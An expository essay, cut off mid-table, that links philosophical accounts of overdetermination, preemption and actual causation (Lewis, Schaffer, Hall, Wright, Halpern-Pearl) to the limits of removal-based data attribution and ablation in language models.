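# Overdetermination and Preemption in Attributing Model Behavior to Training Data and Internal Components

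## How attribution methods find causes by removal

In machine learning, attribution means tracing a trained model's behavior to its causes. If a language model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", researchers can look for the training documents that made it answer that way (data attribution) or the internal parts that did (component attribution). Separate research communities developed around these two questions, each with its own vocabulary, but *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that their techniques are largely the same. Researchers disturb something and observe the output, or they estimate the effect with a calculation that takes less compute.

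Attribution methods usually test whether something is a cause by removing it. They rely on the but-for test, which says that an effect depends on an event if it would not have occurred without that event. If a model retrained without a document no longer answers "Warsaw", the document mattered. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, describe data attribution as predicting that a model trained without certain examples will no longer show the behavior. For internal components, Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, observes that interpretability research takes this view of causation for granted.

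The removal test works well when each effect has one cause. It misleads when two causes were each enough to produce the effect, whether both operated together (overdetermination) or one produced the effect and kept the other from doing so (preemption).

### Training and the transformer

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If only two tokens are plausible, the one with the higher logit has about a 95% chance when the difference is 3 and a 99.99% chance when it is 9.

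Training starts with parameters that produce nonsense. The training program runs a batch of text through the model and computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted that text. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Gradient descent repeats this step through the whole training set.

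A document's only lasting effect is its share of those small steps, in parameters that every other document has also moved. The steps also shrink as the model learns. Yu and colleagues show that the gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A tenth article about Curie's birthplace may therefore do very little to a model that has learned the fact from the first nine.

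Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vector, making it a running sum called the residual stream. The model computes its logits from the final sum.

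Later layers receive the sum of what earlier components add, which doesn't show where each term came from. If one head in layer 9 and another in layer 12 both add the information that the answer is a Polish city, later layers receive the same signal twice and might have needed it only once. There are signs that much of a model's computation happens in parallel like this. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that skipping a single layer in the second half of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B affected the prediction at that position but had very little effect on predictions for later tokens, so these layers seem mostly to refine the current prediction independently of one another. They aren't necessarily redundant, though, since skipping one still affected the current prediction.

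### Removing documents and removing parts

Leave-one-out retraining is the simplest but-for test for training data. Researchers train a model on the full dataset, train it again without one example, and record how its behavior changes. Scoring every example in a set of n takes n + 1 training runs, which rules the method out for large models. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that training is also partly random, so two runs on identical data can give different predictions, and the effect of removing one example is hard to distinguish from that noise.

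Testing removals by retraining takes many runs, even at toy scale. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test of just 50 examples from a training set of 1,024 passages, on the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. With 50 random seeds for each comparison, it took 2,550 runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) shows why so many are needed. In its experiment with a small network and a dataset about concrete, the spread of outputs across retraining runs looked nearly the same whichever example was missing, and a removal only slightly shifted the average.

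Most practical methods therefore estimate the leave-one-out effect. Influence functions, for instance, estimate it from gradients, without retraining. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), whose software library *Bergson* implements several such methods, state the underlying assumption that the effect of removing a set of examples is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one. This assumption fails when examples are redundant. Researchers also check their estimates by removal. In one test in *DATE-LM* (2025), the training data contain planted falsehoods, such as the claim that an Italian cheese comes from Canada. The researchers delete the ten examples that an attribution method ranks highest for each subject, retrain, and count how often the model still repeats the falsehood. Deleting ten at once makes it less likely that remaining copies will hide the effect of the deletion, provided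 that the method also ranks the copies high.

A component is any internal part that a researcher can alter separately, such as an attention head, a layer or a neuron. Ablation is the counterpart of leaving out a document. It replaces a component's output with zero, an average or another uninformative value while the model runs. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) compare it to lesion studies in neuroscience, where the loss of an ability after damage to a brain region is evidence of what the region did. Ablation needs no retraining, so it takes far less compute than experiments that remove training data.

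Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. In Mueller's example, the prompts are "The manager" and "The managers", which call for "is" and "are". The researcher records a component's output on the plural prompt, inserts it into the run on the singular prompt, and measures how far the model's prediction shifts toward "are".

Researchers use experiments like these to assemble circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components that is supposed to carry out a particular task. Geiger and colleagues describe testing a circuit by ablating everything outside it, after which the behavior should survive.

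### Two parts, either of which is enough

A device has two parts, A and B, and its output is on whenever at least one part is on. Both parts are currently on.

| What the researcher removes | What is left | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | A and B | on |
| A | B | on |
| B | A | on |
| A and B | nothing | off |

Testing the parts one at a time covers only the middle two rows and gives each part an effect of zero. Adding those scores gives a predicted effect of zero for removing both parts, which misses the entire effect.

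Networks are rarely so all-or-nothing, but a milder version of the problem remains. Suppose "Warsaw" leads its only rival by 9 logits, and A and B each contribute 6 logits to "Warsaw". Removing A cuts the lead to 3, and the probability of "Warsaw" falls from 99.99% to about 95%. Removing both puts the rival ahead by 3, and the probability falls to about 5%. Measured in probability, each part appears to matter little on its own, even though removing both reverses the prediction. Measuring in logits avoids this problem, because each removal lowers the lead by 6 whether or not the other part is still present.

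Mueller gives a similar example, in which two neurons drive a third that is already close to its maximum activation, but concedes that when several causes in a network push the same way, their effects often add, so ablation can detect each one. In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet shown clear simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Preemption was better documented, since some components had been found to take over when another is ablated. How often removal fails in practice is therefore an empirical question, and the answer depends on how much redundancy there is in networks and their training data.

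### How much duplication there is

Much web text is duplicated. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, says that the developers had 38.7 billion web documents after a first round of filtering. Removing exact copies eliminated 67% of them, and further passes for near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The developers then deliberately reintroduced some repetition, using the best pages up to seven times.

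Deduplication catches copies much better than it catches restatements. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) lists near-duplicates, paraphrased templates and pages with redundant content among the things that survive even aggressive deduplication. Comparing whole documents also misses much of the repetition. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that otherwise distinct documents often share a quotation, a navigation bar or a piece of code.

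For facts, the restatements matter most, since dozens of differently worded articles may give the same birthplace. Yu and colleagues simulated this by training a model on invented facts and varying how many documents taught each one. On one of their tasks, as the number rose from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that EK-FAC, an influence-function method, ranked correctly fell from 0.70 to 0.45. This drop doesn't cleanly measure overdetermination, because Yu and colleagues trace much of the trouble to the way methods average scores over all the tokens in a document, and they counted a document as correct if it taught the fact, whether or not removing it would have changed the answer.

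Duplication among components is harder to establish. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) sorted the 9,984 neurons of BERT, an early transformer, into groups whose activity rose and fell together over about 44,000 tokens of text. They kept one random neuron from each group and trained simple classifiers on those neurons. The classifiers did as well with 15% of the neurons as with all of them. For XLNet, a similar model, 8% was enough. Much of the information in the neurons was therefore duplicated, but BERT itself still ran with every neuron in place, so the experiment doesn't show what BERT would have done without the other 85%.

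Pruning deletes parts of a model to make it more efficient. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, cites one study in which 70 to 90% of BERT's heads could be removed with little loss in performance, and another in which only 17 of a translation model's 48 heads caused a substantial drop when ablated one at a time. *Hopscotch* (2025) reports skipping up to seven entire attention blocks in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with an average performance loss under 3% after rescaling the outputs of the remaining blocks.

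Much larger models tolerate this too. Many are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, the experts, and uses only a few for each token. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) deleted half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2 in a single step, and accuracy on code generation fell by at most 2%.

Distillation, the training of one model to imitate another's outputs, is weaker evidence. In *SlimQwen*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined it with pruning to shrink a model from 80 to 23 billion parameters. In one comparison, a pruned and distilled model averaged 73.45 over eight benchmarks, against 82.68 for the original and 61.66 for a model of the same design trained from scratch on the same budget. The pruned model still fell short of the original, even though its surviving parts had plenty of further training in which to learn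 what the removed parts had done.

A component that can be removed without loss may have a backup, or it may be irrelevant to the task. Dalvi and colleagues explicitly count irrelevant components as redundant. Whether a component looks redundant also depends heavily on the task. Chowdhury (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off 729 attention heads of GPT-2 XL that looked redundant on a standard benchmark. The model's predictions on that benchmark improved slightly, but it reproduced 91.5% fewer memorized passages. Pruning results therefore make backup causes likely, but they don't show that any particular output had one.

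### Produced, needed, sufficient

Asking loosely what caused an output does little harm when every effect has a single cause. When causes are redundant, the question could mean three different things: what would be enough to produce the output, what would change it if removed, or what actually produced it.

Either part of the device above would be sufficient on its own. Circuit researchers test a circuit for sufficiency by ablating everything else and checking whether the behavior survives. Coresets, small subsets of a training set that can stand in for the whole, are also sufficient sets. Hammoudeh and Lowd contrast them with most influence methods, which look for necessary points, whose removal would hurt the model even with many other examples still there. One of ten interchangeable documents may be sufficient but is not necessary.

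Leave-one-out retraining and ablation directly measure whether removing a training example or internal component changes a model's output. When either of two parts is enough to produce the output, removing one leaves the output unchanged, but removing both changes it. The effect of removal is the right thing to measure for anyone who wants to make a model forget a private phone number, because deleting one source is no use if another will supply the same number.

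What produced the output depends on what happened in the actual run. If A and B were both active, both produced it. If A was active and suppressed B, A alone produced it, even though removing A would release B and leave the output unchanged. Removing either one alone changes nothing in both cases, so single removals cannot distinguish a cause that acted from a backup that stayed inactive.

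## Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to build a theory of causation on the but-for test. *Causation* (Lewis, 1973) proposed defining causation by what would have happened without the cause, as an alternative to regularity theories. Those theories define a cause roughly as a member of a minimal set of conditions that together guarantee the effect, given the laws of nature. A backup that never acted can fit that definition too. The cases that trouble Lewis's theory are now the standard examples of redundancy.

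### Dependence and chains

Lewis's theory is about particular events, such as the shattering of one bottle. An event e causally depends on an event c if both happened and c passes the but-for test, meaning that e would not have happened without c. Lewis evaluates this last claim by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. The claim is true if some world that lacks both events is more similar to the actual world than any world that has e but lacks c.

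The most similar worlds usually match the actual one until just before c, so removing an event leaves its causes in place. If a barometer had shown a higher reading, for example, the air pressure would have been the same and the barometer would have been wrong. Removal experiments on models automatically leave earlier causes in place too. Ablating a head in layer 9 leaves layers 1 to 8 unchanged, and deleting an article from the training data doesn't delete the press release that the journalist copied.

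In Lewis's theory, an event c causes e if e depends on c, or if a chain of dependence connects them, as when e depends on some event d and d depends on c. Such a chain can exist even if e would have happened without c, because dependence at each link doesn't guarantee dependence from end to end. Lewis relies on these chains to handle cases with a backup cause.

### Kinds of redundancy

Lewis's *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986) defines two events as redundant causes of an effect if all three occur, the effect would also have occurred if only one of the two events had, and it would not have occurred if neither had. This definition covers every case below. Lewis then divides redundant causes by what actually happened. In overdetermination, the two events have an equal claim to being causes, so either both are causes or neither is, whereas in preemption only one is a cause.

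**Symmetric overdetermination.** Two rocks thrown at a bottle hit it at the same instant, each hard enough to shatter it, so the shattering doesn't depend on either throw. *Overdetermining Causes* (Schaffer 2003) uses a window and two vandals, and specifies that neither rock arrives first or knocks the other off course. Lewis (1973) left such cases out, explaining in a footnote that he had no firm opinions about them.

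In **early preemption**, something cuts off the backup cause well before the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives an example in which assassins A and B both take aim at a dictator, and B holds fire on seeing A pull the trigger. The death doesn't depend on A's taking aim, since B would otherwise have fired. But A's bullet in mid-air depends on A's taking aim, and the death depends on that bullet, because by then B has given up. No such chain of dependence connects B's taking aim to the death.

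The intermediate event has to come after the backup is bound to fail and before the point where the two routes would have merged. If it comes too early, removing it lets the backup take over. If it comes too late, it would have happened anyway, so it doesn't depend on the first cause. In a network with a backup head, the result of an ablation can likewise depend on how far along the route the researcher intervenes.

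In **late preemption**, nothing stops the backup cause until the effect has happened. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's then flies through the place where the bottle had stood. Suzy's throw caused the shattering, although Billy's would have shattered the bottle if hers hadn't. Lewis's chains of dependence can't account for this case. Suzy's rock in mid-air depends on her throw, but the shattering doesn't depend on that rock, because Billy's is still on its way. Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, decided that "late cutting" would have been a better name.

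In 1986 Lewis rejected an obvious repair, which is to say that Billy's rock would have caused a different shattering, a moment later. Lewis calls an event fragile if it could not have happened at another time or in another manner, and a fragile enough shattering does depend on Suzy's throw. He rejected the repair because it produces too many causes. A big dinner slightly alters a death by poison because it slows the poison's absorption, and a soldier in a firing squad who refuses to shoot alters the death by one missing bullet, but neither the dinner nor the refusal caused the death.

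Attribution researchers face a similar choice when they decide what to measure. They can measure whether the model still answers "Warsaw", a coarse outcome that many removals leave unchanged, or the exact logit, a very fragile outcome that almost any document or component may shift a little.

Lewis cautiously preferred another repair, which he called quasi-dependence. If Suzy had made the same throw with Billy absent, the process from throw to shattering would have been the same in itself, and the shattering would have depended on the throw. Lewis suggested that Suzy's actual throw is a cause because it belongs to a process of that kind.

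In some cases of preemption, called **trumping**, nothing seems to cut off the backup. Improbable Research's *Trumping Preemption (and A Closer Look at Trumping)* (2016) quotes the case Jonathan Schaffer used to introduce the idea in 2000. By a law of magic, the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog, Morgana casts another at six to do the same, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Merlin's spell is a cause of the transformation, but Morgana's doesn't seem to be.

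Lewis's own version has a major and a sergeant who both shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers hear both and advance, but they obey the senior officer. Quasi-dependence gives the wrong answer here, because the process that starts with the sergeant's shout may be exactly what it would have been if the major had kept quiet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was one reason why Lewis revised his theory in 2000. The new version asks what would happen if an event were slightly different, as well as what would happen without it. If the major shouts a different order, the soldiers do something else. If the sergeant does, they still advance. (Lewis called this relation "influence", but it has no connection with influence functions.)

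The revision has its own problem. If the sergeant had shouted a different order before the major spoke, the soldiers would have obeyed it, so Lewis has to treat that change as too large to count. Philosophers also disagree about whether trumping is preemption or a lopsided form of overdetermination.

### Joint causes, additive causes and the removal table

Redundant causes differ from joint causes, each of which is necessary for the effect. A fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, so the but-for test correctly identifies both as causes. Redundant causes also differ from additive causes, each of which contributes a share of the effect. If two people each pour a liter of water into a bucket, removing either liter lowers the total by one liter.

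The table lists what happens when neither event occurs, when only one does, and when both do. A 1 means the effect occurs, except in the last row, which gives liters of water.

| Case | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination: two rocks at once | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Early preemption: assassins A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Late preemption: Suzy and Billy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
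| Trumping: major and sergeant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint causes: match and oxygen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive causes: two liters of water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Adding up the effects of single removals gives the right total only for the additive causes. For the match and oxygen, the sum is twice the whole effect, and for all four redundant cases it is zero.

Additive causes can also be redundant for a yes-or-no outcome, like the two components that each add to the lead of "Warsaw". Schaffer borrows a similar example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, in which a sledgehammer flattens a chestnut with far more force than necessary.

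The first four rows are identical. Removing both events separates redundant causes from irrelevant ones, which single removals can't do, but it doesn't show which kind of redundancy is present. Further removals won't help, because the table already contains every combination. Swapping Suzy and Billy leaves their row unchanged, so any score calculated from it alone must be the same for both. A method that uses only end results after removals therefore cannot distinguish overdetermination from preemption, or the preempting cause from its backup.

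*A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (Walkingshaw and Erwig, 2011) uses a programming language for modeling causal stories to show that two models can have the same outputs but different causes. In its example, a general and a major both order a private to charge. In one model, either order is enough, while in the other, the general's order keeps the major's from taking effect. The two models give the same output for all four combinations of orders, but the language's causal analysis identifies either order as a sufficient cause in the first and only the general's in the second. The analysis can distinguish them because it examines the connections inside each model.

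Walkingshaw and Erwig conclude that changing a function's inputs and observing its outputs is not enough to identify causes. In their two models, however, each officer can only order a charge or stay silent. If the general could also order a retreat, the private would retreat whatever the major said, and the general's priority would be visible in the output. Substituting a different input can therefore sometimes reveal trumping when removing one can't, provided that the substitute would lead to a different result and the outcome is recorded in enough detail to show the difference.

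### Evidence from the process

The cases differ in what happened between cause and effect. B never fired, and Billy's rock never touched the bottle. Paul and Hall (2013), in *Varieties of Redundant Causation*, emphasize that it can be hard to identify the causes of an effect without knowing the underlying causal structure. They regard late preemption as one of the hardest tests for any theory of causation.

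Researchers can record the activity of every component in a network, so they can check whether a possible backup was active in the original run. But activity alone doesn't show that the backup contributed to the output. The soldiers heard the sergeant but didn't act on his order, and later layers might likewise receive a component's output without using it. For training data, the relevant process is training itself, which the finished model doesn't record.

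Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, tries to state exactly what evidence of preemption would be. The definitions describe a situation as a set of variables linked by equations, and they work with any theory of which variables are causes:

- An overdetermining cause is one that the theory counts as a cause even though it fails the but-for test.
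- A putative cause is one that would pass the but-for test if some of the recognized causes had been different, with some other variables held at their actual values.
- A preempted cause is a putative cause that the theory does not count as a cause.

Billy's throw is a putative cause, since it would have been decisive if Suzy hadn't thrown. If a theory implies that it wasn't a cause, then it counts as preempted. Suzy's throw, oddly, counts as an overdetermining cause, because it was a cause and the bottle would have shattered without it. Dyrkolbotn's term is therefore broader than Lewis's, which applies only when the two causes are on a par.

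A vote for a candidate who won a state by a landslide is a putative cause of the victory, because it would have been decisive if enough of the candidate's other supporters had voted differently. A vote for the same candidate in a state the candidate lost is not a putative cause, because it would have been decisive only if people who supported someone else had voted differently.

Dyrkolbotn then proposes that a putative cause should count as preempted only if some variable that is not itself a cause shows that something blocked it. Otherwise, it should count as a cause. For Billy, that variable is whether his rock hit the bottle. It didn't, but it would have in any scenario that made his throw decisive. If the model leaves this variable out, both throws count as causes. Dyrkolbotn accepts that the verdict depends on how much of the process the modeler has included, and argues that anyone who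 believes there is a blocking mechanism should put it in the model.

A poisoning case tests the principle. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose, Julie gives him a full one, and he dies. Julie's dose was enough by itself, so some theories don't count Jane as a cause. One of these is Joseph Halpern's 2015 definition, under which Jane isn't a cause if Julie could have given no poison, but is a cause if Julie's only alternative was half a dose. Dyrkolbotn finds this dependence on Julie's options hard to justify, since Jane did the same thing either way and nothing stopped her poison from working.

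On Dyrkolbotn's view, Jane is a cause because she contributed, and she would be one even if she had given 1% of a dose. This definition avoids an arbitrary threshold, but it doesn't distinguish large contributions from tiny ones. Applied to training data, it could produce a very long list of causes for a single answer.

### Is each overdetermining event a cause?

Even if nothing blocked either rock, whether each throw caused the shattering is debatable. Schaffer uses "individualism" for the view that each throw was a cause, and "collectivism" for the view that only the pair was. A plain but-for theory implies collectivism, since the bottle would still have shattered if only one of the throws had been made. A theory that defines a cause as something that guarantees its effect, given the laws of nature, implies individualism. Schaffer's survey of the literature lists Mackie and Lewis among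 those who thought intuition unclear and favored collectivism for theoretical reasons.

Schaffer defends individualism by arguing that each throw does everything we expect of a cause. Anyone who knows about one rock can predict the shattering and explain it without mentioning the other. Neither vandal can escape blame by pointing to the other. Schaffer also argues that each throw gives control over the effect, because throwing one rock faster would have made the window shatter sooner. This last argument is weaker than the others because it concerns the timing of the shattering, and stopping one rock would not have saved the window.

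The philosopher D. H. Mellor objected that a cause must make its effect more probable, and a second rock can't do this if the first is already certain to break the window. Schaffer replied that preemption also refutes this requirement. If a vandal with a weak arm breaks the window, and his throw kept a stronger vandal from throwing, then his throw caused the break even though it made the break less likely.

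Louis Loeb argued that an overdetermining cause clearly counts as a cause by itself in some cases but not in others. A person who recalls a name just as a friend whispers it has still remembered it, so the memory must be a cause by itself. But Loeb found it unclear whether either of two assassins who shoot at once killed the victim. Schaffer answers that an unclear verdict is compatible with both views and so doesn't support collectivism.

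Martin Bunzl denied that overdetermination exists. He argued that each rock affects exactly how the window breaks, so both are necessary for the shattering that actually occurred, just as the match and oxygen are both necessary for the fire. Schaffer objects that this requires events to be extremely fragile, meaning that a slight change in how an event happens would make it a different event. By the same standard, he says, a dog barking in the distance would be a cause of a murder.

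In 1986 Lewis took a different lesson from Bunzl and looked for an intermediate event that needs both causes. Suppose two neurons stimulate a third, which fires strongly if both are active and weakly if only one is. Either level of firing is enough to trigger the output. The strong firing depends on both neurons, and the output depends on the strong firing, so each neuron is a cause through a chain of dependence. The 9-logit lead for "Warsaw" could play the same role, since it needs both components. But Lewis's argument assumes that without the strong firing there would have been no firing at all, rather than a weak one. In the model, removing one component leaves the smaller lead, and the answer stays the same.

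Lewis thought common sense had no firm answer where no such intermediate event exists, and he was willing to accept whatever the theory that did best on clearer cases implied. His original theory implies that neither event is a cause, while quasi-dependence implies that both are. Bernstein's *Essays on Overdetermination* traces part of the confusion to a loose definition of overdetermination, which leads philosophers to mix up the questions of what it is, how common it is and whether it is a problem.

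Jaegwon Kim held that overdetermination requires a conspiracy or a remarkable coincidence. Schaffer responds that the eastern and western halves of a single rock can each be enough to break a window, and that they arrive at the same time because forces hold the rock together. Training data fit Schaffer's account better than Kim's. For example, articles about Marie Curie agree on her birthplace because they draw on the same facts and often on one another.

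Both sides can agree that the pair, as one larger event, caused the shattering, because without it the bottle would have survived. They disagree about how much credit each member deserves on its own. Leave-one-out scores are zero for each of two interchangeable documents, as a collectivist would want, but the method never gives the pair the credit that collectivists think it deserves.

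## Definitions of cause that allow for backups

Calling one of two redundant events a cause requires a more permissive definition than the but-for test. Philosophers, legal scholars and computer scientists have all proposed such definitions. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, reviews the main theories of causation and finds that none gives a complete analysis, though some separate useful notions, such as an actual cause and a contributing cause. The definitions below all have known counterexamples, but they fail on different cases.

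### Chains and influence

Lewis's chains of dependence handle early preemption, but they also make causation transitive, so if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. This makes lists of causes very long. The Big Bang, for instance, becomes a cause of today's snowfall. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* quotes the philosopher Ned Hall's reply that this sounds absurd only because people who ask for a cause usually want a notable one.

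In another of Hall's examples, which is harder to dismiss, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, so the boulder counts as a cause of the survival, even though all it did was put the hiker in danger. Something similar could happen in a network if an early attention head adds evidence for a wrong answer and a later head detects and cancels it. The early head would then count as a cause of the right answer.

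Lewis accepted such conclusions in 2000. He described the pattern as a contest in which one side makes a move and the other side wins by responding to it. He thought the losing side's move was one of the causes of the victory, and that people hesitate to say so because such moves usually make the opponent less likely to win.

Others gave up transitivity. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses another of Hall's cases, in which one dose of a medicine is harmless and two are lethal. Monday's doctor treats a patient, so Tuesday's doctor doesn't. The first treatment causes Tuesday's omission, and the omission keeps the patient alive. But the first treatment doesn't keep the patient alive, because without it Tuesday's doctor would have given the only dose. Similarly, when researchers assemble a circuit link by link, showing that one component affects a second and that the second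 affects the output doesn't show that the first affects the output.

Lewis meant his later theory, influence, to handle late preemption as well as trumping. In this theory, c influences e if a range of small changes to c would have changed whether, when or how e happened, and c causes e if a chain of influence connects them. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, or thrown a little sooner, the bottle would have shattered differently. Similar changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference, so only Suzy's throw is a cause.

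Billy's throw does have some influence, since his rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's. Lewis replied that influence comes in degrees and that we may ignore tiny amounts of it. That is reasonable for rocks, but in a network almost every component shifts the logits slightly, so someone has to choose a threshold, and the list of causes will depend on that choice.

### Sufficient sets

In 1965, J. L. Mackie defined a cause as an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. In his example, a short circuit starts a house fire. The short circuit wasn't sufficient by itself, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler. Together these conditions were sufficient, and without the short circuit the others would not have been. The set was unnecessary because the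 house could have burned down in other ways. A backup doesn't stop the short circuit from counting as a cause, because the backup belongs to a different sufficient set.

Mackie found a serious counterexample to his own definition. Factory hooters in Manchester and London both sound at five o'clock, and the workers in both cities go home. If the Manchester hooter sounds, and only the time could have set it off, then it must be five o'clock, so the London workers leave. The Manchester hooter is therefore an INUS condition of the London workers leaving, even though it did not cause them to leave. Mackie responded by requiring causes to be causally prior to their effects, which presupposes some of what the definition was supposed to explain. Like the hooters, two attention heads can respond to the same earlier signal, and the activity of one may then be part of a sufficient condition for an output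 that only the other affects.

Courts have also had to deal with redundant causes. If two people negligently start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have destroyed it, neither person is liable under a strict but-for test. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to excuse a railroad on these grounds when its fire had merged with another. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a test that gives the result the courts wanted, and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed it in detail from 1985 onward.

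Wright's test is called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As Halpern states it, A is a cause of B if some set of events that actually occurred was sufficient for B but would not have been sufficient without A. Each fire passes because it belongs to a sufficient set that leaves out the other fire. Each of ten interchangeable articles about Marie Curie would also pass, as long as one article is enough for the model to learn her birthplace. Under NESS, each overdetermining event is therefore a cause, as it is under Schaffer's individualism.

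Wright's test has more trouble with preemption. In a case Wright discussed, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can take effect. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for Pamela's death, and the drinking alone is not, so Claire's poisoning counts as a cause. Wright replied that the sufficient set must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect, which she wasn't. Halpern finds this unconvincing because the poisoning and the drinking already guarantee her death. If she is alive when the poison takes effect, it kills her, and if she isn't, she is already dead. It is also unclear where the additions should stop, since the set might also need to include Pamela's lack of immunity and the fact that nobody gave her an antidote.

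Halpern attributes the problem to the word "sufficient", which the NESS test leaves undefined, and thinks a proper definition needs an explicit causal model. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) had already given a formal definition in the spirit of NESS. It provably agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition, described below, under conditions that hold in every example Halpern and Judea Pearl had considered.

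Unequal contributions are also awkward. Wright discusses two defendants who discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent, when 14 units are enough to cause an injury. The larger discharge is a but-for cause. The smaller one isn't sufficient alone, and it isn't necessary once the set contains the first defendant's 15 units. It passes the test only if the set may contain a smaller discharge by the first defendant, say 4 units, instead of the full 15. Halpern thinks this should depend on whether the first defendant could control the amount or could only switch the flow on and off.

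### Dependence and production

The important fact in Pamela's case seems to be that the poison never did anything. *Conceptual Analysis of Causation* (De Vreese and Weber, 2008) describes Ned Hall as probably the most influential pluralist about the concept of causation. Hall concluded that the word "cause" covers two different relations. One is dependence, which the but-for test measures. The other is production, in which one event brings another about.

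Hall divides the common beliefs about causation between dependence and production. Omissions can be causes in the sense of dependence, as when a patient stays ill because a doctor forgot the medicine. Production is transitive. It is also local, meaning that a continuous series of intermediate events connects the cause to the effect. Finally, it is intrinsic, meaning that whether a process counts as production depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature, so the presence of backups makes no difference.

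Suzy's throw produced the shattering, although the shattering didn't depend on it. An effect can also depend on something that did nothing to produce it. In another of Hall's cases, a bombing depends on a fighter escort that shoots down an enemy plane, which would otherwise have stopped the bomber from reaching its target. An attention head might similarly suppress a second head that would otherwise have suppressed a third. Ablating the first head would then change the output, even though the third head produced the answer.

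Neither dependence nor production covers an escort that has a backup. Suppose a second fighter would have shot down the enemy plane if the first had missed. The first fighter protected the bomber, but it didn't produce the bombing, and the bombing no longer depends on it. Hall leaves some room for this case by allowing that dependence may come in several varieties. For instance, the bombing does depend on the first fighter if the second fighter's inaction is held fixed.

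Hall was much more confident of the distinction than of any analysis of production. He offered such an analysis only as a speculation, and restricted it to deterministic laws without backward causation or action at a distance in time. A computer running a trained network could satisfy those restrictions.

### Halpern's definition, clause by clause

Halpern and Pearl based their definition of cause on keeping some things fixed while asking what depends on what. They published versions of it in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

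All three versions start from a causal model, which is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables or background facts outside the model. No variable may depend on itself, either directly or through other variables. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. A transformer's computation on a single prompt already has this form, since each component computes its output from the outputs of earlier components. Ablation and patching are interventions on this model.

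The candidate cause X is one or more variables with the values they actually had. It is an actual cause of an effect if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X had those values, and the effect occurred.
- **AC2.** There are other values for X, and a set W of other variables, such that the effect would not have occurred if X had taken those other values while everything in W kept its actual value.
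- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC1 rules out events that never happened. AC3 requires that a cause include no unnecessary events. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

AC2 does most of the work. If W is empty, it is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. If W isn't empty, the variables in it are the witness. They stay at the values they really had, which stops a backup from taking over. (Halpern's formal witness also lists the new values of X.)

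Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of cause is the right one, and judges this one by how well it handles the standard examples.

### The rocks, with equations

The model has five variables, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Both children throw, so the two throws are 1. The other equations are:

- Suzy hits = Suzy throws
- Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy does not hit
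- Bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

The second equation encodes the fact that Suzy's rock gets there first. The table shows what follows from different interventions.

| Intervention | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy hits | Billy hits | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
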